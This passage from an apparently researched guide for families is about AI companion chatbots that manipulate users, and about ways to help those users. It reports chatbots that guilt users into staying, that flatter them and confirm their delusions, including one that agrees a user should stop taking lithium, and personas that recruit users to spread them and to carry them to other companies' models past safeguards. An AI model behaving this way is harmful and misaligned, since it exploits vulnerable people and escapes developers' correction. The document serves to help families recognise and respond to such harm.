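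Later experiments found that the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15 and carried little risk for the company. When 1,137 people read the replies, the begging and the physical restraint made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. They recognised the curiosity hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't put them off the app. One participant in the Jessie experiment wrote on Reddit that it reminded them of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left.

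### Caring for a chatbot that seems to suffer

That comment describes what De Freitas thinks can happen with AI. He uses the term *caregiving capture* for keeping users engaged by making the AI seem distressed or in need of them. Psychologists distinguish between attachment, which leads people to seek comfort when they are upset, and caregiving, which leads them to comfort someone else. A companion that soothes the user and also pleads not to be left alone appeals to both. Leaving then means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help.

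De Freitas offers the farewell audit as direct evidence. The audit shows that apps send such pleas, but the experiment with Jessie gives the theory little support. Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed, and begging kept people for the shortest time of the five tactics. Some participants mocked it, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The researchers argued that guilt needs a relationship and that 15 minutes is too short to form one. This is plausible, but it means nobody has yet tested caregiving capture on the people it is supposed to affect.

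De Freitas makes two predictions that would test it:

- If researchers make people more attached to a companion, for example through repeated chats or by personalising it, its displays of distress should keep them talking for longer.
- Feeling responsible for the AI should help explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after allowing for the comfort they get from it.

He also suggests, though this too is untested, that teenagers may be especially susceptible, as may older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after.

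The logs that Moore and colleagues studied contain examples of this loyalty. Users often feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot. One promised to stop paying "the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here". Another, who was in love with the chatbot, came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. This user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

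We can't tell from such cases whether people stayed attached to the AI because they wanted to protect it, or wanted to protect it because they already loved it. Either way, proving that the chatbot gives bad advice probably wouldn't address their reason for defending it, since people don't usually abandon someone in their care for being wrong.

### Personas that recruit defenders

Some users go on to campaign for their chatbot in public. In the online essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes a pattern that became common on Reddit in April 2025, mostly among GPT-4o users. A user would announce that their chatbot had "awakened" as a *persona*, a character with its own name and concerns. They would post a manifesto that the persona had written, lose interest in their old topics, and let the chatbot write more and more of their comments.

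Many then took up a project on the persona's behalf. Some called for AI rights or set up forums. Others shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", files that describe a persona in enough detail to revive it in a new chat. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked.

Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, and points out that biological parasites don't need to intend anything. On this view, personas that get their users to spread them become more common, and the rest disappear. Lopez thinks this selection is the most likely explanation but takes seriously the possibility that the personas act deliberately.

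Public posts are good evidence that some people behave this way, but the evidence for anything beyond that is much weaker. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, but doesn't say how they were chosen or how many fitted the pattern. People who post every day about an awakened AI are easier to find than people who had the same experience and told nobody. Lopez also says that some of the relationships seem harmless and that it still isn't clear what the phenomenon is.

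One commenter on the essay offered a simpler explanation, misguided altruism. If you believe that a conscious being is trapped and in trouble, it is natural to post strange texts on Reddit to help it. Lopez agreed that altruism was part of the reason but thought many users were also enjoying an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged.

A log in Moore and colleagues' study gives the commenter some support, because the user started the effort to preserve the chatbot's persona. The user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would keep its personality intact despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into conversation after conversation, refining it each time.

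Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, notes that writers have so far used the language of parasites mainly to describe what they see, and asks what the comparison would predict. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that communities interested in AI sentience have converged on the same imagery of mirrors, portals and spirals, but it cites Lopez on the spirals, so it isn't fully independent. *Mind Viruses* (2026) finds similar talk of resonance and persistence in texts that spread from one AI agent to another. But the agents picked up these themes from the prompts that started the spread, and spread among agents doesn't show how people come to join in.

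Lopez's essay may be most useful to families for what it reports about recovery. Users most often recovered after the chatbot told "a lie too blatant". Activity also fell in August 2025, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, although a campaign by users got the model restored within days.

### How AI differs from a human exploiter

Learning the truth may not free an AI user, just as it did not free Vera from the man who had defrauded her. One person in Moore and colleagues' study wrote to the chatbot that it was just an AI and might have lied, but stayed loyal because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

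AI users can also blame the company while staying loyal to the persona. A wife who learns that OpenAI profits from her subscription may think worse of OpenAI and feel sorrier for the chatbot it controls. Criticising the company may therefore not weaken the attachment, and could strengthen it.

Some theories of why people stay with human exploiters apply to AI systems better than others. The investment model fits best. A user who has confided in a companion for a year has a lot to lose by leaving and may have nobody else to talk to. Traumatic bonding fits less well because it depends on fear and intermittent kindness, whereas most AI companions are always kind. De Freitas suggests that sudden updates could make a companion feel unreliable and its user anxious, but this too needs testing. Evan Stark's account of coercive control fits worst. A chatbot can't hit anyone or wait outside their workplace,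 though an AI agent with access to someone's bank account could do some of what a controlling partner does with money.

Often there is also nobody who planned the harm. A fraudster eventually asks for money, which gives relatives something to point to and the police a crime to investigate. A chatbot may never ask for anything that a bank would notice. The company earns more if people keep talking to the chatbot, but usually nobody there has targeted this user or even knows she exists. Her family has no culprit to expose and no good equivalent of the warning "he's only after your money." The exception is when a fraudster uses AI to court the victim, in which case the older advice about fraud still applies.

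Unlike an abusive husband, an AI system can be changed from a distance. A developer can change how a model treats all its users at once, including those whose families have noticed nothing, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update in April 2025. The conversations also leave a written record, which a user can show to a relative or a doctor if she chooses.

But a developer controls only its own product. A user who has saved a description of the persona can paste it into another company's model and carry on. According to Lopez, the chatbot often suggests this itself.

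## Deciding whether a user is being manipulated and needs help

Lonnie DiNello, a 48-year-old graduate student in Connecticut, has three boyfriends, a father figure and a five-year-old son, all played by ChatGPT. A portrait of her with them hangs above her nightstand. According to The Boston Globe's *She was lonely and depressed. Her 'beautiful little AI family' changed everything*, she deleted her Tinder account after asking herself whether she would rather spend the night with a stranger or with them. She has also told them she just wants to live in their world.

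The rest of DiNello's life seems to have improved, though many relatives would be alarmed by now. Before she created these characters, she was too depressed to keep up with daily life. In the months that followed, she came off antidepressants under a psychiatrist's supervision, put more effort into her degree and saw more of her friends. One of them, who has known her since their late teens, says he doesn't have to worry about her as much. Her former therapist wrote that she had become calmer and more hopeful, though DiNello had requested the letter to show the reporter.

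The attachment also left her heartbroken one morning, when the chatbot's style changed and she thought a character had gone. Still, it's hard to find a harm here that would justify stepping in. Dex's wife also had a relationship with beings inside ChatGPT, and her marriage ended. How strange a relationship looks to an outsider is very weak evidence of whether the system is manipulating the user or the user is coming to harm.

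### Signs that outsiders can see

A platform's software can search millions of accounts for some warning signs, but a family can compare the user with the person they knew before. They would know, for example, that staying up until three isn't a change for someone who has always done it.

| Sign | What else could explain it | When it becomes urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Shame, or fear of ridicule | The system, or someone behind it, has asked for secrecy and for money |
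| Lost sleep | Exams, a new baby, ordinary insomnia | Several nights with almost no sleep, especially if the person doesn't seem tired |
| Broken relationships | The relationship was already bad | The user cuts off almost everyone, or stops looking after a child |
| Spending | A hobby the user can afford | A large payment is about to leave the account: call the bank first |
| Stopped medication | Side effects, or a doctor's advice | The user stopped suddenly without telling the prescriber: call a clinician the same day |
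| Talk of harm | Fiction or dark humour | The user means to die or to hurt someone: call emergency services |

Emergency services should also come first if the user is too confused or exhausted to keep themselves or a child safe. Helpers don't need to work out first whether the chatbot caused the crisis. A threat against other people can be a sign that the user is in danger too. The user in Moore and colleagues' logs who decided that OpenAI's employees had to die was the one who died by suicide.

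A clean psychiatric history offers only limited reassurance. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at a medical centre in Tennessee. They found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Of these, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, so their families had no earlier episode to compare it with. The numbers are small and depend on clinicians having recorded chatbot use. But long delays before treatment are associated with worse outcomes in psychosis generally, so a first episode is a reason to get help quickly.

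*Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) lists lost sleep, isolation, drug use, trauma and past psychosis among the factors that make a person more vulnerable. Most of the list comes from research on psychosis that predates chatbots, so it can help identify who might be at risk, but not who is being manipulated.

Secrecy is probably the weakest sign in the table, because users may hide a relationship with an AI to avoid being judged. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of 16 young people who had dated an AI companion, a man in Brazil said the worst part was not being able to tell anyone, because "they will say that you are crazy". Another participant hated lying to his artist friends, who were strongly against AI. Users interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) also hid their relationships to avoid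 being called delusional. A relative who reacts with disgust may confirm the fear that led the user to keep the secret.

The system's own behaviour is better evidence of manipulation, if the user is willing to show the chats. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), which draws partly on diaries and interviews with 16 young adults, describes companions that acted jealous or possessive and pressed for sexual intimacy when the user didn't want it. Pleas not to leave, attacks on the user's friends and encouragement to ignore a doctor are also signs of manipulation. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* warns that a chatbot's advice may conflict with a clinician's, which is one reason to ask why someone has stopped their medication.

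### What the user's defence proves

Affected users often say that the chatbot is the best thing in their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much weight to give such statements. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They call a conversation *disempowering* if it moves users towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values.

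A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales, for beliefs, value judgements and actions. On the beliefs scale, a conversation is mild if the AI fails to correct a wrong statistic and severe if it confirms a delusion. On the actions scale, a conversation is mild if the user asks "should I send this now?" and severe if they hand over decisions in many areas of life. Among 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs and about 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort actions.

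The researchers graded a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline, on all three scales.

Among conversations in which the distortion seemed to have taken effect, ratings were well below the baseline when users seemed to have adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own or done something against their values. But users who had taken on false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated their conversations above the baseline.

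The fall in ratings doesn't show that users generally come to see the harm. The researchers recognised distorted actions partly by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from someone who had sent a message that Claude drafted. People who regret taking advice will naturally rate it badly, so the result is close to true by definition.

The evidence has other limits. People who press the thumbs buttons aren't typical users, and Anthropic thinks their ratings over-represent very good and very bad conversations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The team saw conversations one at a time, so it couldn't tell whether a user regretted something a month later. Claude's grades were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that's a loose standard on a scale with only four steps.

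The result on false beliefs matters most for families. A user in a delusional spiral may sincerely praise the chatbot in much the same way as someone it was really helping, so families can't tell from praise alone whether the user is being manipulated.

A user's denial can't settle the question either. If a relative treats both agreement and denial as signs of manipulation, nothing the user says can count in the chatbot's favour. Claims that somebody can check are more useful. DiNello said her friendships had improved, for example, and a friend confirmed it. Somebody can usually also check a user's claim that work is going well or that the doctor agreed to a lower dose.

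### Where users and relatives disagree

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm sent to the Human Line Project, a support group run by Etienne Brisson. Users wrote 95 of the reports about themselves, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each report and recorded what it mentioned.

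| What the report mentioned | Users | Relatives, friends and others |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Use for most of the day, or in very long sessions | 14.7% | 31.1% |
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |

One explanation for the gap is that users can't see what is happening to them. A person who lacks insight is unlikely to report lacking it, and someone who talks to a companion all day may not feel isolated. The other explanation is that outsiders report the worst cases. A wife is more likely to file a report after a divorce than after a few odd conversations, and all 11 divorces were in reports by people other than the user.

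Both explanations are probably partly true. Hospital admissions were about equally common in the two groups, which counts against the idea that outsiders' cases were much more severe overall. The first explanation also has a problem, because all 95 users had already decided that a chatbot had harmed them, so they had more insight than people like Dex's wife may have. The study has no reports from users who think nothing is wrong, and the gap between them and their relatives could be even wider.

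The isolation figures are especially hard to interpret because the form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves, which may have prompted more of them to mention it. To separate the possible explanations, researchers would need to ask a user and a relative about the same case, which this study didn't do.

The lower half of the table shows that users were much more likely than their families to mention that they couldn't control their use or that the chatbot had encouraged harm. Users had read the messages and felt the urge to keep using the chatbot, while their families had seen effects such as missed dinners. A relative who asks only other relatives will miss much of the evidence of manipulation.

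### The case for leaving people alone

AI companions relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that people underestimated how much better a companion would make them feel. A relative who has never used one may make the same mistake. In a six-week study that De Freitas cites, college students who were given a wellness companion had better well-being at the end than students who weren't.

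UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from the trial that compared daily texting with a person and with a chatbot. Among its 296 first-year students, two weeks with a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. De Freitas points out that the students who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, which may have given human contact an advantage.

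Outcomes may be worse over longer periods. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The associations were small. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell whether companions replace friends or people with fewer friends turn to companions.

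In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely (by a tenth of a standard deviation) and saw more people in person. But most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and all had agreed to stop for $40 a week. Someone in love with an AI companion might react very differently to losing it.

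So the benefits are real enough that nobody should intervene just because a user has an AI companion, but they don't rule out manipulation. Harvey, one of the victims Whitty and Buchanan interviewed, found his relationship with a romance fraudster therapeutic.

Some relationships also end without anyone's help. Of the 439 people in Zhang and colleagues' follow-up, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. One woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* started a relationship with a companion after a break-up and deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. Seven of that study's 16 participants had broken up with a companion, but five of them went back, so waiting makes sense only while the harm is mild.

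**Users object to being treated as ill.** One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members, wrote of a companion, "He will never abuse me, cheat on me, or take my money". In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 of the forum's top posts. The model classified 25.4% as showing a clear net benefit to the user's life, 3.0% as showing net harm, 9.5% as showing emotional dependency and 4.6% as showing some loss of touch with reality.

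These figures can't show how often companions do harm. The posts were the most popular ones on a forum that exists to support such relationships, and people who had left one in distress would be unlikely to write a popular post there. A second language model also agreed only moderately with the first one's classifications.

Still, the forum's members are right that loving a chatbot isn't an illness. Many of them know they are talking to an AI, and the forum bans discussion of whether AI is conscious. Their objection is a good reason to ask about sleep, money and safety before asking about the romance. The objection is much weaker if someone has stopped eating or emptied a savings account.

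**The relative who reports the manipulation may be the one mistreating the user.** A young man in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said that his mother had always been emotionally abusive and that his AI companion was the only one he could turn to. DiNello is estranged from much of her family after what she describes as an abusive upbringing. If a controlling husband reports that a chatbot has turned his wife against him, the chatbot may have helped her see how he treats her. Taking it away could then remove the only confidant he doesn't control.

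The chatbot's opinion of the relative isn't good evidence either. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude confidently called partners "abusive" or "narcissistic" based on only one side of the story. Complaints that the user made before they started using the chatbot, or that other people witnessed, would be better evidence. It also matters whether the relative checks the user's phone, controls their money or objects to their human friends as well. Someone other than the relative should talk to the user alone, as domestic abuse services do, because people may not speak freely in front of someone they fear.

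### A decision procedure

1. **Is anyone in danger now?** If so, call emergency services. If money is about to leave, call the bank.
2. **What has got worse since the user started talking to the system?** Ask the user and at least one other person who knows them well.
3. **What has the system done to influence them?** Ask which system they use, what for and how often, and look at the chats if they offer.
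4. **Does the user's own account hold up?** Check what can be checked, including any complaint about the person who is worried.
5. **Decide what to do.** If there is both manipulation and serious harm, try to help, starting with contact. If there is harm but no sign of manipulation, get help for the harm itself, for example from a doctor or a debt adviser. If there is manipulation but little harm, stay in touch and look again in a few months. If there is neither, leave the person alone.

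Reaching the fifth step doesn't entitle anyone to overrule the user, which takes a stronger justification.

The two cases that follow are invented.

**Ruth (invented)** is 71 and widowed. Her son discovers that she has spent two hours every evening for eight months with an AI companion called Walter, and that she wears a ring for him. Nobody is in danger. Her sleep hasn't changed, she still sings in a choir, and she can afford the $20 a month she pays. When she shows her son the app, he notices that whenever she says goodnight, Walter tells her how lonely he'll be. She says she didn't tell her son about Walter because she thought he would laugh at her. A friend from the choir has known for months and thinks Ruth has been livelier. The goodnight messages are manipulative, but they seem to have done her little harm. Her son tells her what he thinks of them, doesn't criticize the ring, and decides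 to ask her about Walter again in three months.

In an invented example, Callum is 29 and has bipolar disorder. For three weeks he has been working on a theory of gravity with a chatbot. He sleeps three hours a night and isn't tired. He has quit his job, and he stopped taking lithium after the chatbot agreed that it was dulling his mind. His sister calls his psychiatric team without going through the rest of the list, because sleeplessness after stopping lithium could be the start of mania. If he had talked about dying or hurting someone, she would have called an ambulance.

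While she waits for the team to call back, she works through the other questions. Callum proudly shows her the chats, in which the chatbot blames his friends' doubts on jealousy. He says he has never felt better, which may be true, but mania can also feel that way. He adds that she has always tried to run his life. She takes this seriously and asks a cousin he trusts to see him alone. The cousin comes back worried too. She decides that he needs help and that she won't start by arguing with him about gravity.

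## Keeping contact and getting the person to accept help

In the invented case of Callum, his sister wants him to see his psychiatric team, but he thinks he has never felt better. Many relatives would start by arguing, as the clinical psychologist Xavier Amador did with his brother Henry, who had schizophrenia. Amador (2015) recalls answering Henry's denials with one dose of "reality" after another, which made them both angrier and left them distrusting each other.

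Arguing can also feed a delusion. Runkle (2019), a college teacher, describes believing during her first psychotic episode that her employer had sent helicopters to spy on her. Her brother asked why the military would spend so much on one part-time instructor. She could see his point, so she decided the stakes must be higher and she was somehow the key to an anti-terrorism investigation. Agreeing with her didn't help either. When another relative advised her not to reveal all her "evidence" at once, she was relieved somebody else was suspicious too.

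Facts change some people's minds, but only while they are still willing to listen. So relatives first need to stay in contact and get the person to accept some help, which doesn't have to be about the chatbot. The best evidence on how to do this comes from families of people with drinking problems.

### How CRAFT works

Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT) is a programme for relatives of someone who refuses treatment for alcohol or drug use. The therapist sees only the relative, usually for 8 to 12 sessions, and teaches them to make sober time more rewarding for the person than drinking or using drugs.

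*The Community Reinforcement Approach* (Meyers, Roozen and Smith, 2011) gives the example of a husband who likes watching television with his wife after dinner, usually when he has been drinking. The therapist first discusses the risk of violence with the wife and practises with her what she will say. At breakfast, the wife tells her husband that she enjoys their evenings together but from now on will join him only when he hasn't been drinking. If he starts to drink, she politely leaves the room. She has to do this every time, and the therapist would have her do the same with other things he enjoys.

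Nobody has tested CRAFT for chatbot use, so the right-hand column below is only a suggestion.

| Step | With a drinker | With a chatbot user |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the relative is safe | Ask about past violence and threats, and make a safety plan | The same, and ask whether the user now sees the relative as an enemy |
| Map the triggers | Work out what comes before the drinking, what the person gets from it and what it costs them | Notice whether the user opens the app after a row, when lonely or when unable to sleep |
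| Reward time away | Share an activity the person likes while they are sober | Plan something enjoyable for the hour when the user usually logs on |
| Let natural consequences happen | Stop making excuses to the person's boss | Stop paying for the subscription or covering for missed work |
| Offer help at the right moment | Suggest treatment after a bad night, with an appointment ready | Suggest a doctor when the user complains of exhaustion, or a support group when they begin to doubt the chatbot |
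| Improve the relative's own life | Return to a course, job or friendship | The same |

The safety check comes first because some later steps are meant to be unpleasant for the drinker, who may react with violence. The mapping then keeps the relative from rewarding the wrong behavior. For example, a mother who only sits down with her son when he is upset about his chatbot may be giving him a reason to stay upset.

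A relative can let a user who oversleeps after a night of chatting explain that to their employer, but shouldn't stand by while the user loses their home or stops taking lithium.

A person's willingness to accept help may not last, so CRAFT therapists prepare a rapid intake plan that lets treatment start soon after the person says yes. Before suggesting help to a chatbot user, family or friends might find a doctor who has heard of delusional spirals.

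CRAFT also tries to make relatives happier, whether or not the person enters treatment. Meyers and colleagues describe a mother who has put off finishing her degree to look after her 19-year-old daughter, who uses drugs. The therapist might help her choose one course and ask a neighbour to check on the daughter during class. In their summary of the trials, relatives became less depressed, angry and anxious even when the person refused treatment.

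### Whether CRAFT gets people into treatment

*Engaging the unmotivated in treatment for alcohol problems* (Miller, Meyers and Tonigan, 1999) randomly assigned 130 relatives and friends of drinkers to one of three kinds of counselling, each lasting up to 12 hours. One group learned CRAFT. Another prepared for a *Johnson intervention*, a meeting where the family confronts the drinker with the damage and explains the consequences of refusing treatment. Counsellors encouraged the rest to join Al-Anon, a fellowship that teaches families of drinkers that they can't control another person's drinking and should look after themselves.

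Psychiatric Times reports that at six months, 64% of the drinkers whose relatives learned CRAFT had entered treatment, compared with 30% in the Johnson group and 13% in the Al-Anon group.

CRAFT clearly did best, but the comparison makes it look a little better than it is. Al-Anon doesn't aim to get drinkers into treatment, so a low rate of treatment entry doesn't mean it failed its members. Robert Meyers, one of the three researchers, also helped develop CRAFT.

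The Johnson figure is harder to interpret because many families who prepare for the confrontation never hold it. In a small 1989 study by Michael Liepman and colleagues, only seven of 24 families went through with it, and the drinkers in six of those seven families entered treatment. This could mean that confrontation works if families can bring themselves to do it, or that the families who went ahead had the drinkers most likely to agree to treatment.

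Families have an extra reason to be wary of confronting an AI user. If the chatbot has already told her that her family doesn't understand her, a room full of relatives reading prepared statements will look to her like proof.

*Community reinforcement and family training and rates of treatment entry* (Archer, Harwood and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 14 studies of CRAFT. In the pooled randomised comparisons, people whose relatives had learned CRAFT were about twice as likely to enter treatment as people in the comparison groups (rate ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.51 to 2.75). But people counted as entering treatment if their relatives reported that they had attended at least one session, and the reviewers rated 12 of the 14 studies as weak.

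Two later trials were less encouraging. Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues tested CRAFT with 249 relatives of drinkers at 18 ordinary Danish alcohol clinics (*Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats*, 2022). After three months, 29% of the drinkers whose relatives attended six CRAFT sessions had entered treatment, compared with 15% of those whose relatives only received a self-help book. The difference wasn't statistically significant (odds ratio 2.27, confidence interval 0.80 to 6.41), and only 60% of the relatives answered the follow-up, so the sessions may have helped a lot or not at all.

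*Potential predictors affecting outcomes in a randomized controlled trial of support programs* (Siljeholm and Hammarberg, 2025) analysed a Swedish trial with 113 parents of young adults whose drinking or drug use was hazardous. In the CRAFT group, 33% of parents reported that their son or daughter had sought treatment within 24 weeks, compared with 31% in the group given ordinary counselling. The counsellors in the second group took the parents' worries seriously, looked at who could support them and encouraged family activities. Parents in both groups also reported less substance use and better relationships.

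Both trials compared CRAFT with another form of help, and the Danish book taught CRAFT's own methods, so the trials don't show that supporting relatives is useless. They suggest that a family that can't find a CRAFT therapist may lose less than the 1999 results imply, as long as it finds someone competent to talk to.

In a Swedish study, young people who had been in treatment within the previous six months had about four times the odds of seeking it again. If a chatbot user once got on well with a therapist, the family may do better to suggest that therapist than a specialist the user has never met.

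### Gambling and internet use

Gambling looks more like chatbot use than drinking does, because it involves no drug and is easy to hide. In the gambling studies that Archer and colleagues reviewed, only 12.5% to 23% of gamblers entered treatment, and CRAFT did no better than the comparison groups (rate ratio 0.98, 0.55 to 1.75).

But the three comparisons behind that ratio all tested a CRAFT workbook, in one case with a couple of phone calls. The review's ratio for workbooks comes from the same three comparisons, so we can't tell whether CRAFT fails with gambling or workbooks fail with everyone. Another gambling study provided therapists, and two of the 16 gamblers entered treatment. Those therapists had received six hours of CRAFT training, and none of the gambling studies offered treatment for the gambler through the same service.

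Archer and colleagues also suggest that relatives find gambling harder to detect than drunkenness, which also makes it harder to reward the person at the right time. This applies at least as much to chatbots. A wife can usually smell alcohol, but she can't tell whether her husband is reading the news on his phone or talking to a companion.

The closest trial to chatbot use is a very small one by Horita, Seki and colleagues (2024), *Videoconference-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Parents of Adolescents With Internet Addiction*. It randomly assigned 13 Japanese parents to either 12 weekly video sessions based partly on CRAFT or a waiting list. Their children, aged 12 to 20, scored high on a questionnaire about problems caused by internet use, including games and social media. On average, scores fell by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale among children whose parents had the sessions,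 and rose by 1.75 points in the other group. With data from only nine families at the end, this difference could easily be due to chance. The trial also excluded adolescents with severe psychosis or an imminent risk of suicide, so it provides no evidence about the most dangerous cases.

### Motivational interviewing and LEAP

*Motivational interviewing* is a way of talking to people who are in two minds about changing, whereas CRAFT changes what happens around them. William Miller, who led the 1999 trial, introduced it for counsellors in the early 1980s. The counsellor asks open questions, repeats back what the person seems to mean, and draws out the person's own reasons for change. If the counsellor supplies the reasons instead, the person tends to argue for staying the same. A husband could ask his wife what she would like more time for, which is more likely to get her thinking than telling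 her she spends too long on her phone.

The evidence for motivational interviewing is extensive but mixed. In 2011, Geir Smedslund and colleagues pooled 59 studies of its use for alcohol and drug problems. Motivational interviewing did better than no treatment, though the benefit shrank over the following months, and it did no better than other active treatments. Richard Gray and colleagues tested a related therapy with 409 schizophrenia patients in four European cities and found it no better than health education.

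Those studies tested professionals. *Motivational Interviewing for Loved Ones in Early Psychosis* describes a course that teaches relatives the basic skills in four one-hour sessions and two practice calls. Of the 31 relatives who signed up, 94% completed at least three sessions. Boston Medical Center reports that in a later randomised pilot, relatives who took the course felt much better and had less conflict at home than those still waiting for it. These are good reasons to teach relatives, but neither study shows that the patients became more willing to accept treatment.

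Amador's method is LEAP, which stands for listen, empathise, agree and partner. The Treatment Advocacy Center (2024), an American organisation concerned with severe mental illness, describes it as his version of motivational interviewing. He designed it for people with *anosognosia*, a lack of insight that he attributes to brain changes rather than denial. In Psychwire's *How to help someone come to terms with their illness*, he says that people can accept treatment without understanding that they need it.

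The relative first listens to find out what the person wants, feels and believes. Improving MI Practices' *L.E.A.P*, a handout for families, warns that listening is pointless if the relative learns nothing from it. The relative then empathises with the person's feelings, which doesn't require endorsing the belief behind them. Next, the relative looks for something they both agree on, such as wanting to sleep better, and sets aside their disagreements. Finally, the two work on that goal together.

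A handout from Georgia's Council of Accountability Court Judges calls LEAP "evidence-based", which overstates the evidence. The trial its supporters cite was reported in a one-page conference abstract in 2009, which Amador wrote with two others, and it tested LEAP as a therapy for patients. Tsisar, Zentner and colleagues (2026), in *Family psychoeducation to support patients with psychotic illness*, followed 13 relatives for two years after a nine-week course that included LEAP. The burden the relatives reported didn't change significantly overall. Some comparisons showed significant improvement at six months, but not at 12 or 24. The study had no control group and didn't measure whether the patients accepted more help.

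LEAP is still a sensible way to talk to someone, and trying it has little downside. The case for it rests mostly on clinical experience and on how badly arguing tends to go.

### How the conversation might go

Suppose Callum's sister argues with him, saying that his theory of gravity is nonsense, that a chatbot will agree with anything, and that he is manic because he stopped taking lithium. Callum answers that she hasn't even read it and has always tried to run his life. He goes back to his laptop and tells the chatbot, which replies that she must be jealous too.

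Using LEAP, she starts by asking, "What's it like, working on this all night?" Callum says the ideas come fastest at three in the morning and that only the chatbot can keep up. "So you're scared that if you stop, you'll lose it," she says. He says yes and adds that he has had a headache for days, and she asks him about it.

Then he asks whether she believes in the theory. Amador advises relatives to hold back their opinion until the person asks for it, then give it humbly. "I could be wrong, and I don't want to fall out over it," she says, "but no, I don't. We both want your head clear enough to work. Would you talk to your nurse about the sleep, if I come with you? You don't have to mention gravity." He agrees to ten minutes.

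A nurse who knows Callum will now see how little he is sleeping and can bring up the lithium herself, even though he hasn't admitted that he is ill or that the chatbot has misled him. His sister hasn't lied to him, so he won't discover a deception later.

Real conversations rarely go this well the first time, and relatives may need to repeat them over weeks. Callum can't safely wait that long. If he refuses, his sister should tell the psychiatric team and press them to assess him anyway.

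Runkle's sister did something similar when Runkle said that the neighbours had closed their blinds as part of the investigation. Her sister said she saw it "a little differently" and pointed out how strongly the sun was shining on the windows. Runkle felt able to consider this because her sister hadn't insisted on being right. Runkle warns that this approach may not work when symptoms are severe.

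### The Human Line support group

The peer group that Dex co-founded is now part of Etienne Brisson's Human Line Project. The group has grown from four people to about 200 according to NPR, or about 400 according to The Hustle. Members can find someone to talk to on its Discord server at any hour instead of opening the chatbot. The group also holds four video meetings a week, and its supporters use LEAP.

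The moderators began screening applicants because, when the group was easier to join, users who were still in crisis posted long messages, often written by AI, arguing that their delusions were real. Moderators now meet applicants on a video call first. Harrison Dupré reports that new members then write an introduction and often realise how closely their story resembles everyone else's. Some stay silent at first, reading or listening to meetings with their cameras off.

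Users and families have some separate channels because their needs differ. People who have recently come out of a spiral often want to talk about their delusions in detail, and some still speak of their chatbot with reverence. Hearing this can be very painful for someone whose marriage has just ended. Most channels are open to everyone, and both groups can join a weekly call. James, the man who had tried to free ChatGPT, told NPR that hearing from families showed him where he would have ended up if he hadn't stopped.

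The group may help relatives as much as it helps users. One woman flew to her son, who was using methamphetamine and had an all-consuming relationship with ChatGPT. On some nights, Dex texted with her while she sat at the top of the stairs and her son screamed in the basement. Marie, whose mother is close to a chatbot, said she no longer had to worry about wearing out her husband and friends by talking about it.

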